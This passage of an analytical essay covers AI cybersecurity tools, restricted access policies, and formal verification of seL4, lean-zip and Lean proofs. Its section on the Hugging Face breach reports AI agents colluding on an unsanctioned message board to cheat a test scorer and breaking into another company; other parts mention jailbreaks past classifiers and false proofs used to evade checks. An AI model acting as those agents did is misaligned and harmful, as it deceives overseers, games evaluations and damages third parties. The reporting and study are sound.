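The security company Trail of Bits, which came second in DARPA's patching competition, has published one of the more detailed accounts of what a defender can do with such access. In its Patch the Planet project, a collaboration with OpenAI, its engineers work with more than 30 open-source projects to find and fix bugs before others report or exploit them.

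Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* describes how engineers gave the model a class of bugs to look for in zlib, a compression library that much other software uses, without specifying a method. Reviewers had already read zlib's code thoroughly, so instead of reading it further, the model built fuzzing programs for about a dozen parts of the library. The project's existing fuzzing had not reached some of these parts in the same way. Trail of Bits estimates that a skilled researcher would have needed weeks for the same work.

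The model also discarded a weak finding without help. It had caused a real crash early on, but rated the crash as one that no realistic program would trigger. Anthropic's scanner was less selective in what it reported to curl's maintainers. Trail of Bits attributes the model's selectivity partly to its engineers' strict rules about what counted as a reportable bug, so a less experienced user might get much noisier results.

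Several findings were still in coordinated disclosure when Trail of Bits wrote its account, and it gave no total, so outsiders cannot yet judge how serious they are. Trail of Bits is also OpenAI's partner and may have an interest in praising the product. But it warns that the same tools let casual attackers fuzz a program properly without the skill this used to require, and that the advantage goes to whoever finds and fixes the bugs first.

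### What a head start requires

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) calls the benefit of Glasswing "a window of time" in which defenders could find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers had similar models. For such a policy to work, four things have to be true:

- The restricted model can do something important that public models cannot.
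- Attackers cannot get an equally capable model for some months.
- Defenders can install repairs before those months are over.
- The developer can tell defenders from attackers.

### A lead in exploits more than in finding bugs

Mythos Preview was better than other models at writing exploits, which was what worried Anthropic most. People still disagree about whether it was also much better at finding bugs.

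Free models can find some vulnerabilities. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a CyberScoop reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a flaw in a WordPress plugin, an add-on for building websites. The search, testing and report took six hours. More than 40,000 sites use the plugin, and the flaw could let an attacker make unwanted changes through a logged-in administrator's browser. A security company confirmed the flaw within 24 hours, and the flaw received a CVE number.

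Otto chose a plugin because it was an easier target than an operating system that thousands of researchers have already examined, and doubts that the bug will matter much. The case provides little evidence about the kind of exploit that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. But many websites depend on lightly examined software like this plugin, and withholding the strongest models does not protect such software from people using free ones.

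### Seven months at most

Anthropic never expected Mythos to keep its lead. The Decoder reported in May that GPT-5.5-Cyber performed roughly as well as Mythos on security benchmarks. That is accurate for some tests, but GPT-5.5 was weaker at writing exploits. OpenAI also restricts access to its model, so this competition did not by itself give attackers an equal tool.

The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, roughly a match for Mythos 5, did so in November, about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A headline on the technology site VKTR mentions a report that an unauthorized group gained access to Anthropic's "most dangerous AI", presumably Mythos Preview, within days of its launch. If the report is true, the group had the same head start as the partners.

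Developers could repeat the policy with each new model. If open-weight models stay several months behind, defenders with early access would always have that lead, but they would gain little from it unless they could finish each round of repairs within those months.

### Too little time for most defenders

Seven months covers two full 90-day disclosure periods, with about a month left over. A flaw that one of the first partners found in April could be public by November, with its patch widely installed, but that might not be true of a flaw found in September.

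Defenders who joined later had much less time before Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared. The organizations that Anthropic added in June had five to six months, corporate customers who began scanning their code with Mythos 5 in late August had two to three, and security staff who applied for the new tiers in October had one or two at most.

The first partners found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in about a month, by Anthropic's count. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. A release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Neither Anthropic nor the partners have published how many of the ten thousand they have fixed. In open-source software, where Anthropic publishes a count, most reported flaws still had no known patch in November.

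Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the strongest security tools. It had given access to about 200 organizations, at most 0.1% of that number. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations had spent two months lobbying for access. Anthropic and OpenAI, both private companies, were deciding which banks and hospitals could test their systems with the best tools.

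The share of organizations admitted understates the coverage. Anthropic chose many partners because others depend on their software, and for most of the June group it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a hospital without access to Mythos benefits too, but it still has to install the fix, and nobody else will look for flaws in the programs it wrote itself.

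In August, Anthropic responded by giving more defenders the model's results without access to the model itself. Security companies can build Mythos 5 into products that return only one kind of output, such as a list of suggested patches. Anthropic also set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for organizations that help secure open-source projects. Like the April credits, the fund pays for computing. But it is better suited to the current bottleneck because its stated purposes include patching and making projects resistant to whole classes of attack.

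With this arrangement, the developer does not have to judge the intent behind every prompt. But an attacker who got someone else's code scanned could still use the list of unpatched flaws. Anthropic says that Claude Security is for scanning code the customer owns, and that Anthropic and its partners have measures against abuse.

### The same request from both sides

A program's maintainer and an attacker may use the same words to ask an AI model to find vulnerabilities in the program, so Anthropic's classifiers block ambiguous security requests as well as clearly harmful ones. As a safety margin, they also block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic says most jailbreaks found so far have only bypassed the blocks on requests within this margin.

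Safeguards mostly interrupt honest users, because honest users far outnumber attackers. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions. At 5%, the classifiers would interrupt 50,000 of every million sessions. If 1,000 of those million sessions came from attackers, which is an invented figure but probably a high one, then 49 of every 50 interrupted sessions would be harmless, even if the classifiers caught every attacker.

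Not all of those sessions would concern security, and an answer from Opus 4.8 is much better than no answer. But the weaker model may not be enough for someone repairing a difficult bug. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would be affected. Anthropic has said since the launch that it will narrow the classifiers as they improve, but its first major change, after the Amazon report, broadened them.

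Verification helps because it adds information that the request does not contain. A penetration tester with a public record of past work is much less likely to be a criminal than an anonymous user. But an identity check cannot show what an approved person will do next, and criminals can steal an approved person's account. So both companies also require secure logins and monitor for misuse, and Anthropic limits how many people in each organization can use the more permissive tiers.

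These checks favor large organizations. Independent researchers can get Defense Access, which covers confirming a vulnerability, but developing exploits requires Red Team Access, which individuals cannot apply for. Independent researchers find many serious bugs, and a maintainer with a long queue is more likely to act on a report that includes a working exploit. Reviews for Red Team Access are also taking longer than the two-week target because demand is high. Anthropic acknowledges that approved users still run into blocks on permitted work and says it is trying to reduce them.

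OpenAI likewise expects to widen access as it gets better at verifying users, confirming that they have permission to test a system, and detecting misuse. Until then, both companies will turn away some honest defenders. Those defenders can use open-weight models without asking anyone, as can attackers.

### An attack from inside the laboratory

Checks on customers cannot prevent an attack that begins inside an AI company. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main model involved was an internal one. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own test, according to the California broadcaster KQED. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behavior over six days at OpenAI for the evaluation group METR and reported their findings in *Brief independent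 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, which were outside the agreed scope. In August OpenAI said it would slow its development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California sued OpenAI on November 16. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, according to Boone (2026) in *California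 sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from these practices. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

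## seL4 and HACMS: what proof achieved before AI, and what it cost

If a program were proved to have no flaws of a certain kind, its defenders would no longer have to find those flaws before attackers with ever stronger models did. Researchers in Australia completed the best-known proof of this kind in 2009, long before AI could help them, for seL4, the kernel of about 10,000 lines mentioned earlier.

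A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a flaw in it can undermine every program on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that its designers kept as small as they could. It manages memory, shares out the processor's time and passes messages between programs, while device drivers and everything else run outside it. A program can use a block of memory or contact another program only if it holds a capability, a token that the kernel checks.

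### From specification to C code

In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) linked three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification defines what each kernel operation does. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The third is the C code, which programmers wrote by hand to make it run fast.

The proof shows that each description refines the one above it, meaning the more detailed one never does anything the more abstract one forbids. For example, the specification might treat the programs waiting for the processor as a list, while the C code stores them as a chain of records that point to one another. The researchers define a relation R that holds when the two represent the same situation, here when following the pointers yields the list. They then prove for every operation that if R(s, σ) holds and the C code goes from state s to s′, the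 specification allows a step from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds. So if the code and specification match at the start, they still match after any number of operations.

This argument fails if another part of the kernel can break the chain of records, so the researchers also had to prove that every operation leaves the chain intact. A property that holds before and after every operation is called an invariant, and seL4 needed more than 150 of them. They accounted for about 80% of the work of linking the two specifications, the harder of the two steps.

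If its assumptions hold, the proof guarantees that the kernel never crashes, enters an endless loop, or lets a program take it over through a buffer overflow or a malformed request. The proof models user programs as able to do anything their access allows, so it covers malicious programs too.

The proof also exposed 144 defects in the C code, beyond the 16 already found through student projects and an adaptation to another type of processor. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification and similar slips, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

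*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes the proofs the team added over the next few years. They show that a program cannot change data without the right capability and that, in a suitable configuration, it cannot learn another program's secrets. They also show that the compiled machine code matches the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

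### What the proof leaves out

The 2009 proof covers 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. It leaves out the other 1,200, which start up the machine, and 600 lines of assembly code, which control the processor directly. The 2014 results still assume that this code, the hardware and the handling of the processor's caches are correct. The proof about secrets does not cover leaks through the caches, where one program learns about another by timing its own memory accesses. The results apply only to particular ARM processors, and the version for machines with several processor cores remains unverified.

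The specification may also be wrong. Klein and colleagues accept a cynic's objection that the proof shows only that the code has "precisely the same bugs" as the specification. They reply that the specification is a third the size of the code and uses simpler concepts, so whole classes of bugs cannot occur in it. The later security proofs further check the specification against properties that users want.

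### 20 person-years or 27?

Published figures for the effort range from 11 to 27 person-years, mainly because they cover different work.

| Person-years | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | designing and writing the kernel |
| 11 | the part of the original proof specific to seL4 |
| 13 | the kernel and that part of the proof |
| 20 | the original proof, including 9 person-years on general tools |
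| 25 | the kernel, proof and tools, by an early rounded count |
| 27 | the original proof and tools (20.5), a faster way of passing messages (0.4), security (4.1) and machine code (2.0) |

The right figure is 20 person-years for the proof that the C code meets its specification, and 27 for the longer chain from security properties down to machine code. The early count comes from NICTA (2009), the research center where the team worked, and the 2014 paper gives 22.7 for the same work. The 27 excludes another 2 person-years the team spent on a formal language for describing which programs hold which capabilities.

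Proving the kernel correct took about nine times as much work as writing it. With the tools in place, Klein and colleagues expected a similar new kernel to take 8 person-years, 6 of them for the proof. They put the cost of the kernel and original proof at $362 a line, compared with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for a demanding security certification that offers less assurance. The 2009 paper gave the rule of thumb as $10,000, which the team later called a typo.

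Keeping a proof up to date also takes work. A small optimization that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. One change to how programs reply to messages affected less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the proof, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. A proof about software that changes every week would need constant repair.

### A quadcopter and a helicopter

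DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2017, tested whether such proofs could protect a real vehicle. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how a hired red team first attacked the unmodified vehicles, with six weeks of access to the source code and documents. The team took over a small quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator and crashed the operator's computer. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that within an hour the team also compromised the other aircraft, Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself.

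Cofer's team then rebuilt the software of both aircraft. Each had a mission computer, which communicated with the ground, and a flight computer, which kept the aircraft stable. The researchers verified some parts, rewrote others in the memory-safe language Ivory, and isolated the rest.

| Part | Quadcopter | Little Bird |
|---|---|---|
| Mission computer's operating system | seL4, verified | seL4, verified |
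| Flight computer's operating system | eChronos, verified | VxWorks, unverified, shielded from outside contact by the mission computer |
| Flight control software | rewritten in Ivory | partly rewritten in Ivory |
| Camera software | unverified, isolated by seL4 | unverified, isolated by seL4 |

Memory safety is a much weaker property than the full correctness proved for seL4, but the researchers also proved some properties of the whole system. For example, they proved that the quadcopter discards any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.

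After the first phase, the red team again had six weeks and full access to the source code, but failed to break into the quadcopter by radio. In the second phase, the quadcopter's camera software ran on Linux in its own partition, a section of the computer that seL4 separates from the rest. The red team received administrator access to that partition, so it could run any code there. It destroyed the camera application during a flight, but could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight controls. It had no more success with the helicopter.

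These are strong results because the attackers began with more knowledge and access than most real attackers get. But the tests excluded attacks on the hardware, and nobody can prove that a radio link will survive jamming. Six weeks of work by one team is also little evidence of what a larger or more capable group could do. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that DARPA later invited anyone at the DEF CON hacking convention to try, and that nobody succeeded. That adds a little evidence, though attendees had only a few days.

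The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), is less flattering than most summaries of the program. It credits the builders with an unprecedented level of security against many important kinds of attack, but says that vulnerabilities remained. One aircraft could leave the area its software was supposed to keep it in, because the specification did not match what its designers wanted. The red team could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because the model of how quickly it could brake was poor. Other weaknesses were in radio security, much of which the program had excluded, and in tools that gave weaker guarantees than their users believed.

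Cofer and colleagues nevertheless write that the red team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the parts of the two aircraft they had rebuilt. The accounts are probably compatible if "vulnerability" means a failure to carry out the specification, though that distinction would matter little to someone whose aircraft had just left its permitted area.

### Attacks that nobody has thought of

The quadcopter's builders did not have to predict what the red team would try. Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist who works on formal verification, has argued more generally that a proof of what a program does also rules out attacks that nobody has invented yet.

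His example is an internet service that adds positive numbers. Suppose its specification requires only that every output be positive, and someone has proved that the service meets this requirement on every possible input. If some input let an attacker run code of their choice inside the service, the attacker could make it output zero, which the specification forbids. The proof covers every input, so no such input can exist.

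The specification in this example contains nothing about buffer overflows or any other method of attack. It only has to forbid at least one thing that the attacker's code could do, so whoever writes it doesn't need to know more about attacks than the attacker does. A more skilled attacker or a better AI model can find stranger inputs and try more of them, but the proof already covers every input.

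The argument is valid under two conditions. The first is that the attack must break the specification. An attacker who reads the service's stored passwords without changing its outputs has not made it output zero, so the proof doesn't rule this out. It would do so only if the specification also covered secrets, as it does in the later seL4 proofs. The argument also doesn't apply to an attacker who can only make the program choose among actions that the specification allows.

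The second condition is that the mathematical model must include everything the attacker can affect or observe. If an attacker can alter the hardware, or learn a secret from how long a calculation takes, a proof whose model leaves out hardware faults and timing gives no protection against those attacks. The HACMS braking model failed in a similar way, because the proof assumed a vehicle that could stop sooner than the real one.

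Tests of CompCert, the verified C compiler, show the difference between what a proof covers and what it assumes. Fisher and colleagues describe how John Regehr's team tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs. Some were in CompCert, but only in an unverified early stage and in its model of the hardware. In six years of processor time, the team found no case where the verified part compiled code wrongly, although every other compiler tested had such errors. A stronger attacker would presumably find none either, and would therefore concentrate on the assumptions.

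### The cost of larger programs

If proof offers this much protection, the obvious question is why people have not verified all important software. The essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* blames cost above all, along with missing tools and the poor adoption of software that people have already verified. It estimates that the effort grows with the square of the amount of code:

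E(n) = P × (n/L)²

Here E(n) is the effort for a program of n lines, and P is the effort a reference project of L lines required. With seL4 as the reference, P is 20 person-years and L is 10,000 lines. A program of 100,000 lines is ten times as long, so it needs 100 times the effort, or 2,000 person-years. If AI made the work ten times as fast, the program would still need 200 person-years.

| Lines of code | Person-years | With a tenfold speed-up | With a hundredfold speed-up |
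|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 20 |
| 1 million | 200,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| 40 million (Linux) | 320 million | 32 million | 3.2 million |

A 2008 estimate put the effort of writing the Linux kernel at 7,500 person-years. To verify today's kernel with that much effort, AI would have to speed up the work by a factor of about 43,000. Because verification effort grows with the square of a program's length, a team working ten times as fast can verify a program only about three times as long in the same time.

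The effort might grow with the square of the code's length because each operation has to be checked against each invariant. If a program twice as long has twice as many operations and needs twice as many invariants, there are four times as many combinations to check. The essay itself argues from statistical findings that effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof, that the proof's length grows with the square of the specification's length, and that the specification grows roughly in proportion to the code.

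All this rests on very little data. The value of P comes from one project, and the last of the three findings comes from parts of that same project. The essay acknowledges that it relies on a single reference point and leaves out the effort of writing specifications. The figures that Fisher and colleagues collected for other verified systems allow a rough check. For certiKOS, a 2,000-line program that runs virtual machines, the formula predicts 0.8 person-years, and the work took about 1. For RockSalt, a 100-line checker that keeps untrusted code inside a browser's sandbox, it predicts less than a day, which is too little time to write the 10,000-line proof.

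Both of those programs are smaller than seL4, so they don't show whether the formula holds at the size of Linux, which is 4,000 times as long as seL4. How the parts of a program depend on each other probably matters more than its length. Microkernels are unusually hard to verify because nearly every part affects the others. CompCert consists of more than ten separate stages, and its author could prove each one correct on its own. If Linux consisted of 4,000 independent pieces the size of seL4, verifying them would take 80,000 person-years instead of 320 million. Linux is not built like that, but the comparison shows how much the estimate depends on squaring the length. The formula still gives 96 million person-years if the 20 person-years for seL4 are replaced with the 6 that Klein and colleagues expected for a second proof.

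AI has already changed the value of P. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, trained small language models to suggest the next step of a proof, while other software tested each suggestion and discarded dead ends. Their system proved up to 77.6% of a set of theorems from seL4, compared with under 10% for an earlier attempt with language models. Experts working with the system wrote about 80% less of the proofs themselves, roughly a fivefold saving. But people had already stated these theorems, and working out which invariants a kernel needs is a large part of verification. The later verification of xv6, another small kernel, with AI agents is a better guide to current costs.

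HACMS avoided having to verify Linux by running it inside a partition. Fisher and colleagues compare this to protecting an old building from earthquakes by rebuilding its foundations. A verified kernel of 10,000 lines can then protect the flight controls from millions of lines of unverified code, and adding more unverified code requires no further proof. But the kernel does not protect programs and data inside the partition, as the fate of the camera application showed. A hospital that keeps its patient records on Linux would still need Linux itself to be secure.

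## lean-zip: a verified compression library and the bugs outside its proof

The original proof of seL4 took experts 20 person-years. Early in 2026 Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit Lean FRO, had AI agents write a compression library and prove its most important property in about a week. The library, lean-zip, is a new version of zlib, the widely used C library that Trail of Bits fuzzed with GPT-5.5-Cyber. The agents wrote it in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant (a tool for writing proofs that a computer can check).

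The comparison with seL4 overstates AI's achievement, because a compressor is easier to verify than an operating-system kernel. A compressor only turns one piece of data into another, while nearly every part of a kernel can affect the rest. Even so, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says that six months earlier he would have called lean-zip impossible.

### A rewrite in four steps

*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (De Moura, 2026) describes how Claude built lean-zip with no special training in proofs and little human guidance. Claude first wrote a readable version of zlib in Lean, including its core method, DEFLATE, which replaces repeated passages with references to earlier ones and gives common symbols shorter codes. This version passed zlib's existing tests. Claude then proved theorems about the code. The fourth step, still unfinished in February, was to write a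 faster version and prove that it always gives the same results as the readable one.

That last step also gets around the difficulty of writing specifications. A slow program that is easy to understand can serve as the specification for a fast one. For example, a programmer could use insertion sort, which is slow on long lists, to specify a much faster sorting program.

In The Peterman Post's interview *Creator of Lean*, de Moura says Morrison told the AI to speed up the code without breaking the proofs. Repairing the seL4 proof after a single change once took about a person-year, but de Moura says AI is now extremely good at such repairs. He has an interest in Lean's success, but he also describes having AI rewrite proofs he had not read himself.

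Claude proved nothing about the original C code, so programs that use the C library don't benefit until they switch to lean-zip. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes a project that worked on existing C code. Over 1,595 sessions, AI agents completed 22 theorems about parts of liblzma, another compression library. The theorems establish memory safety under stated conditions, and the work exposed a case where the C standard doesn't define the code's behavior. People kept control of the specifications, and the proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs.

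### What the main theorem covers

Let C(x, l) be the result of compressing data x at compression level l, and let D be the decompression function. The main theorem about lean-zip is that, for every x smaller than one gigabyte and every l,

D(C(x, l)) = x

The equation means that decompressing the compressed data returns the original. Suppose a simple compressor shortens AAAAAA to 6A. If a bug made it write 5A, decompression would return only five letters, and the equation would be false. The proof rules out every such bug in lean-zip for data under the limit.

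The one-gigabyte limit comes from the way Claude built the proof. Programmers who need to show that a function always stops often give it a counter, called fuel, that decreases with each step. They must then show that the fuel lasts until the work is done, and Claude chose a limit that made this easy to prove. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit. By June, Lean FRO (2026) was presenting a later version of the theorem in which the user chooses the maximum output size.

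The theorem doesn't cover very large files. More importantly, it doesn't by itself guarantee that files get smaller or that other programs can open them. A compressor that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the theorem, provided the decompressor did the same. Claude proved further theorems about parts of the format, but much of the evidence that lean-zip works like zlib comes from the tests.

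The theorem also covers decompression only of data that lean-zip itself compressed, but an attacker would send a file that no compressor had produced. The theorem would still hold if the decompressor took a year to process that file or used all the machine's memory.

### A night of fuzzing

An April 2026 blog post, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes how its author asked a Claude agent to attack lean-zip. The author first removed the theorems, specifications and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. This did not weaken the program, because Lean discards proofs when it compiles code. The author also removed an optional link to the C version of zlib, so the agent had only the Lean code to attack.

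The agent ran 16 fuzzers on six parts of the library, including compression, decompression and archive extraction. It also used static analysis, built versions of the program with memory checks, and wrote 48 test files based on past zlib vulnerabilities. The fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours. Four inputs caused crashes, but the agent found no memory-safety bug in the verified code. The agent, which had no information about the proofs, rated lean-zip among the most memory-safe programs it had analyzed.

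The main theorem probably contributed little to this result. Lean is a memory-safe language, and the agent found no memory-safety bugs in lean-zip's unverified code either. A rewrite in another memory-safe language might have done about as well. The theorem instead guarantees that users get their data back intact, which fuzzers looking for crashes do not test. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the safety of Lean code than for the value of this proof.

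### Two bugs outside the proof

The more serious of the two bugs was a heap buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program uses for tasks such as allocating memory. The faulty code was in C++, which is not memory-safe. In some circumstances it reserved too small a buffer, and the runtime then wrote past the end. The bug affected every version of Lean released up to then, so it put other Lean programs at risk too.

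This was a gap in the trusted computing base. Proofs about lean-zip assume that the runtime behaves as Lean's definitions require, which nobody had proved. The author reported the bug, and a proposed fix soon followed.

The other bug allowed a denial of service, an attack that stops a program from working without taking control of it. A malicious archive could make lean-zip request more memory than the machine had, which would crash the program. The standard unzip program checks for this problem, but lean-zip's archive reader did not, and no theorems had been proved about that code.

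Even a complete proof of the compression theorem could not have revealed the bug, because the theorem does not cover archives. Finding it through proof would have required someone to specify how the archive parser must handle a file with false metadata, for example that it must reject the file before reserving memory for its contents.

A malicious archive could also trigger the runtime overflow through this parser. Better checks in the parser would have blocked that route but left the flaw in the runtime. As with the compiler CompCert, the bugs were in the parts without proofs.

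### Does "verified" mislead?

The lean-zip theorem had a size limit and did not cover malicious files. But in the slides for a March lecture, *Lean* (2026), De Moura described the result as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." This encouraged people to expect the whole library to be safe, as they may reasonably do when they hear that it is verified. If a malicious archive crashes a company's server, it matters little to the company that the crash was in the unverified part.

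The blog post's author found no error in any code that the proofs covered, and considers this the more remarkable result, although the post's title suggests that the proof was wrong. Specialists use "verified" to describe particular properties of particular code, and do not expect it to cover everything that runs alongside that code.

The reply defends the proof well, but it is less convincing as a defense of the word "verified". Most people who choose a compression library are not specialists, and an attacker needs only one flaw anywhere in the program. It would be more accurate to call lean-zip a memory-safe library with proved compression and decompression and an unverified archive parser. This description is clumsier, but buyers would know from it where to look for flaws.

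### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Neither lean-zip bug involved a false proof. But every Lean proof depends on a proof checker, which Lean's developers also call a kernel (unrelated to operating system kernels). De Moura says a fast one is about 5,000 lines. A kernel with a soundness bug can accept a proof of a false statement.

One such bug can make every statement provable. Suppose someone has proved both a statement P and its opposite. Since P is true, "P or this program is safe" is also true. But P is also false, so the program must be safe. The same argument works for any claim, so an attacker could use it to attach a proof of safety to a program with a planted vulnerability.

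On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI help. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, or tripled and increased by one when odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, as did nanoda, a separate checker written in Rust. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The Lean team had a fix within an hour. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced a corrected version dated the same day.

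*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes the Lean team's account, which attributes the bug to a missing check in the kernel's code, not a flaw in Lean's logic. The disproof relied on sending a faulty definition directly to the kernel, because Lean's normal input checks would have rejected it. An honest author would therefore have been very unlikely to trigger the bug by accident.

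Nanoda did not have this bug, but the week-old version that accepted the disproof had an unrelated one, and the disproof exploited both. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, so users of the old version were in a patch gap. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for such definitions was translated from the official code.

Brossard (2026) warned in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that a malicious package could spread false proofs to any project that used it. The highest levels of some security certifications require formal proofs, so a false proof could also mislead buyers of certified products. The attack works only if the victim builds or checks the attacker's project, but programmers routinely use strangers' packages.

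Six days earlier, Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) had fixed another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have had such bugs too. De Moura expects more, because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

For a library such as lean-zip, the runtime bug was the more immediate danger because it could make a program written in good faith unsafe even when every proof about it was valid. A soundness bug matters only if someone, or an AI agent trying to evade a check, exploits it to prove something false.

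### Fermat's Last Theorem on one screen

In September 2026 Trail of Bits published a different kind of false proof in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The false proof fits in a screenshot, while Anthropic's complete Lean proof takes 13 million lines.

This was not a kernel flaw. To save time, a Lean user can settle some questions by compiling and running a program instead of having the kernel work through every step. The proof then assumes the program's answer as an extra axiom, so anyone who accepts the proof has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

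While using GPT-5.6 to review code, Trail of Bits found a text-handling function whose compiled code gave a different answer from its logical definition. The two answers contradicted each other, which made it possible to prove any statement, including Fermat's theorem. The kernel correctly checked each step of the Fermat proof, but one of the proof's axioms was false.

Lean's editor still showed the blue check marks that normally indicate a proved theorem. According to Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference*, these marks mean that the kernel has accepted a proof based on the definitions and axioms in the file and its imports, not that those axioms are true. Anyone who listed the proof's axioms would have seen the extra one.

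The Lean team fixed a memory-safety problem in the function about three hours after the report and fixed the disagreement between the two answers within five days.

### Checking a stranger's proof

Lean's developers recommend a tool called Comparator for checking proofs from untrusted people or AI models. The user first writes the theorem separately. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, so that malicious code cannot interfere with the later check, and exports it as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it uses Lean's kernel to check the exported proof and compares the proved theorem with the user's version.

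| Defense | What it can catch | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the theorem | a statement weaker than the one advertised | a bug in the checker |
| Listing the axioms | unproved assumptions, including trust in compiled code | a kernel bug, as in the Collatz case |
| Comparator | malicious build code and a substituted theorem | a bug in the official kernel |
| Independent checker | a bug in only one checker | a shared bug, or a separate bug in each checker |

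In November 2026, L. Alpöge released a machine-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about a function closely related to the prime numbers. Researchers used these defenses to check the proof, which has 175,187 files. In *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, Schiller (2026) built it in 52 hours of computer time, confirmed that it proved the standard statement from Lean's three usual axioms, and searched the files for known ways of bypassing the kernel. Others ran nanoda on about 1.48 million definitions and theorems and found no errors.

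J. L. Nielsen objected that the proof was empty because one of its intermediate conditions was true by definition. Schiller confirmed that the condition was trivial but rejected Nielsen's conclusion. If every step is valid, a trivial step cannot make the final theorem false or weaker. By the same reasoning, a company that receives a proof about software has to read the specification and the definitions it uses, but not the proof.

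Using several proof checkers helps more against accidents than against attacks. If each of three checkers would wrongly accept one in a thousand accidentally flawed proofs, and their errors are unrelated, all three would accept only one in a billion. But an attacker can search for a bug in each checker, and AI makes those searches faster. If each search takes a month, getting a flawed proof past all three takes about three months, plus the work of fitting the bugs into one proof.

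More checkers are still worth having, especially independently written ones. The Lean Kernel Arena runs public tests of such checkers, and its maintainers are asking for more false proofs that checkers should reject. Carneiro, who wrote the lean4lean checker, is also trying to prove it correct.

Human reviewers provide another defense. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a September essay, reports that everyone who reviewed the Collatz disproof could see that it was a cheat, and that Claude could too. Max and Thomas, who wrote the essay, have bet $256 on whether this will last. Max expects that within a year an AI-written false proof will pass Comparator and deceive experienced Lean users for at least 48 hours. Thomas, who writes tools for Lean, also expects more soundness bugs but thinks experts will spot a false proof sooner, because a trick that gets past the kernel usually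 looks odd when they examine the proof in other ways.

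## Security software in SPARK: what agents prove and what they evade

A valid proof can be about the wrong property, however good the proof checker is. In July 2026, Tobias Philipp published a study of a large project that had this problem. AI agents wrote security software in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for proof, and a tool called GNATprove checked it. The software included encryption methods (some meant to resist quantum computers), TLS 1.3, IKEv2 (a protocol that sets up keys for virtual private networks), and a client for the messaging network Matrix. GNATprove proved 49,280 individual claims, called proof obligations, such as that a certain line never divides by zero.

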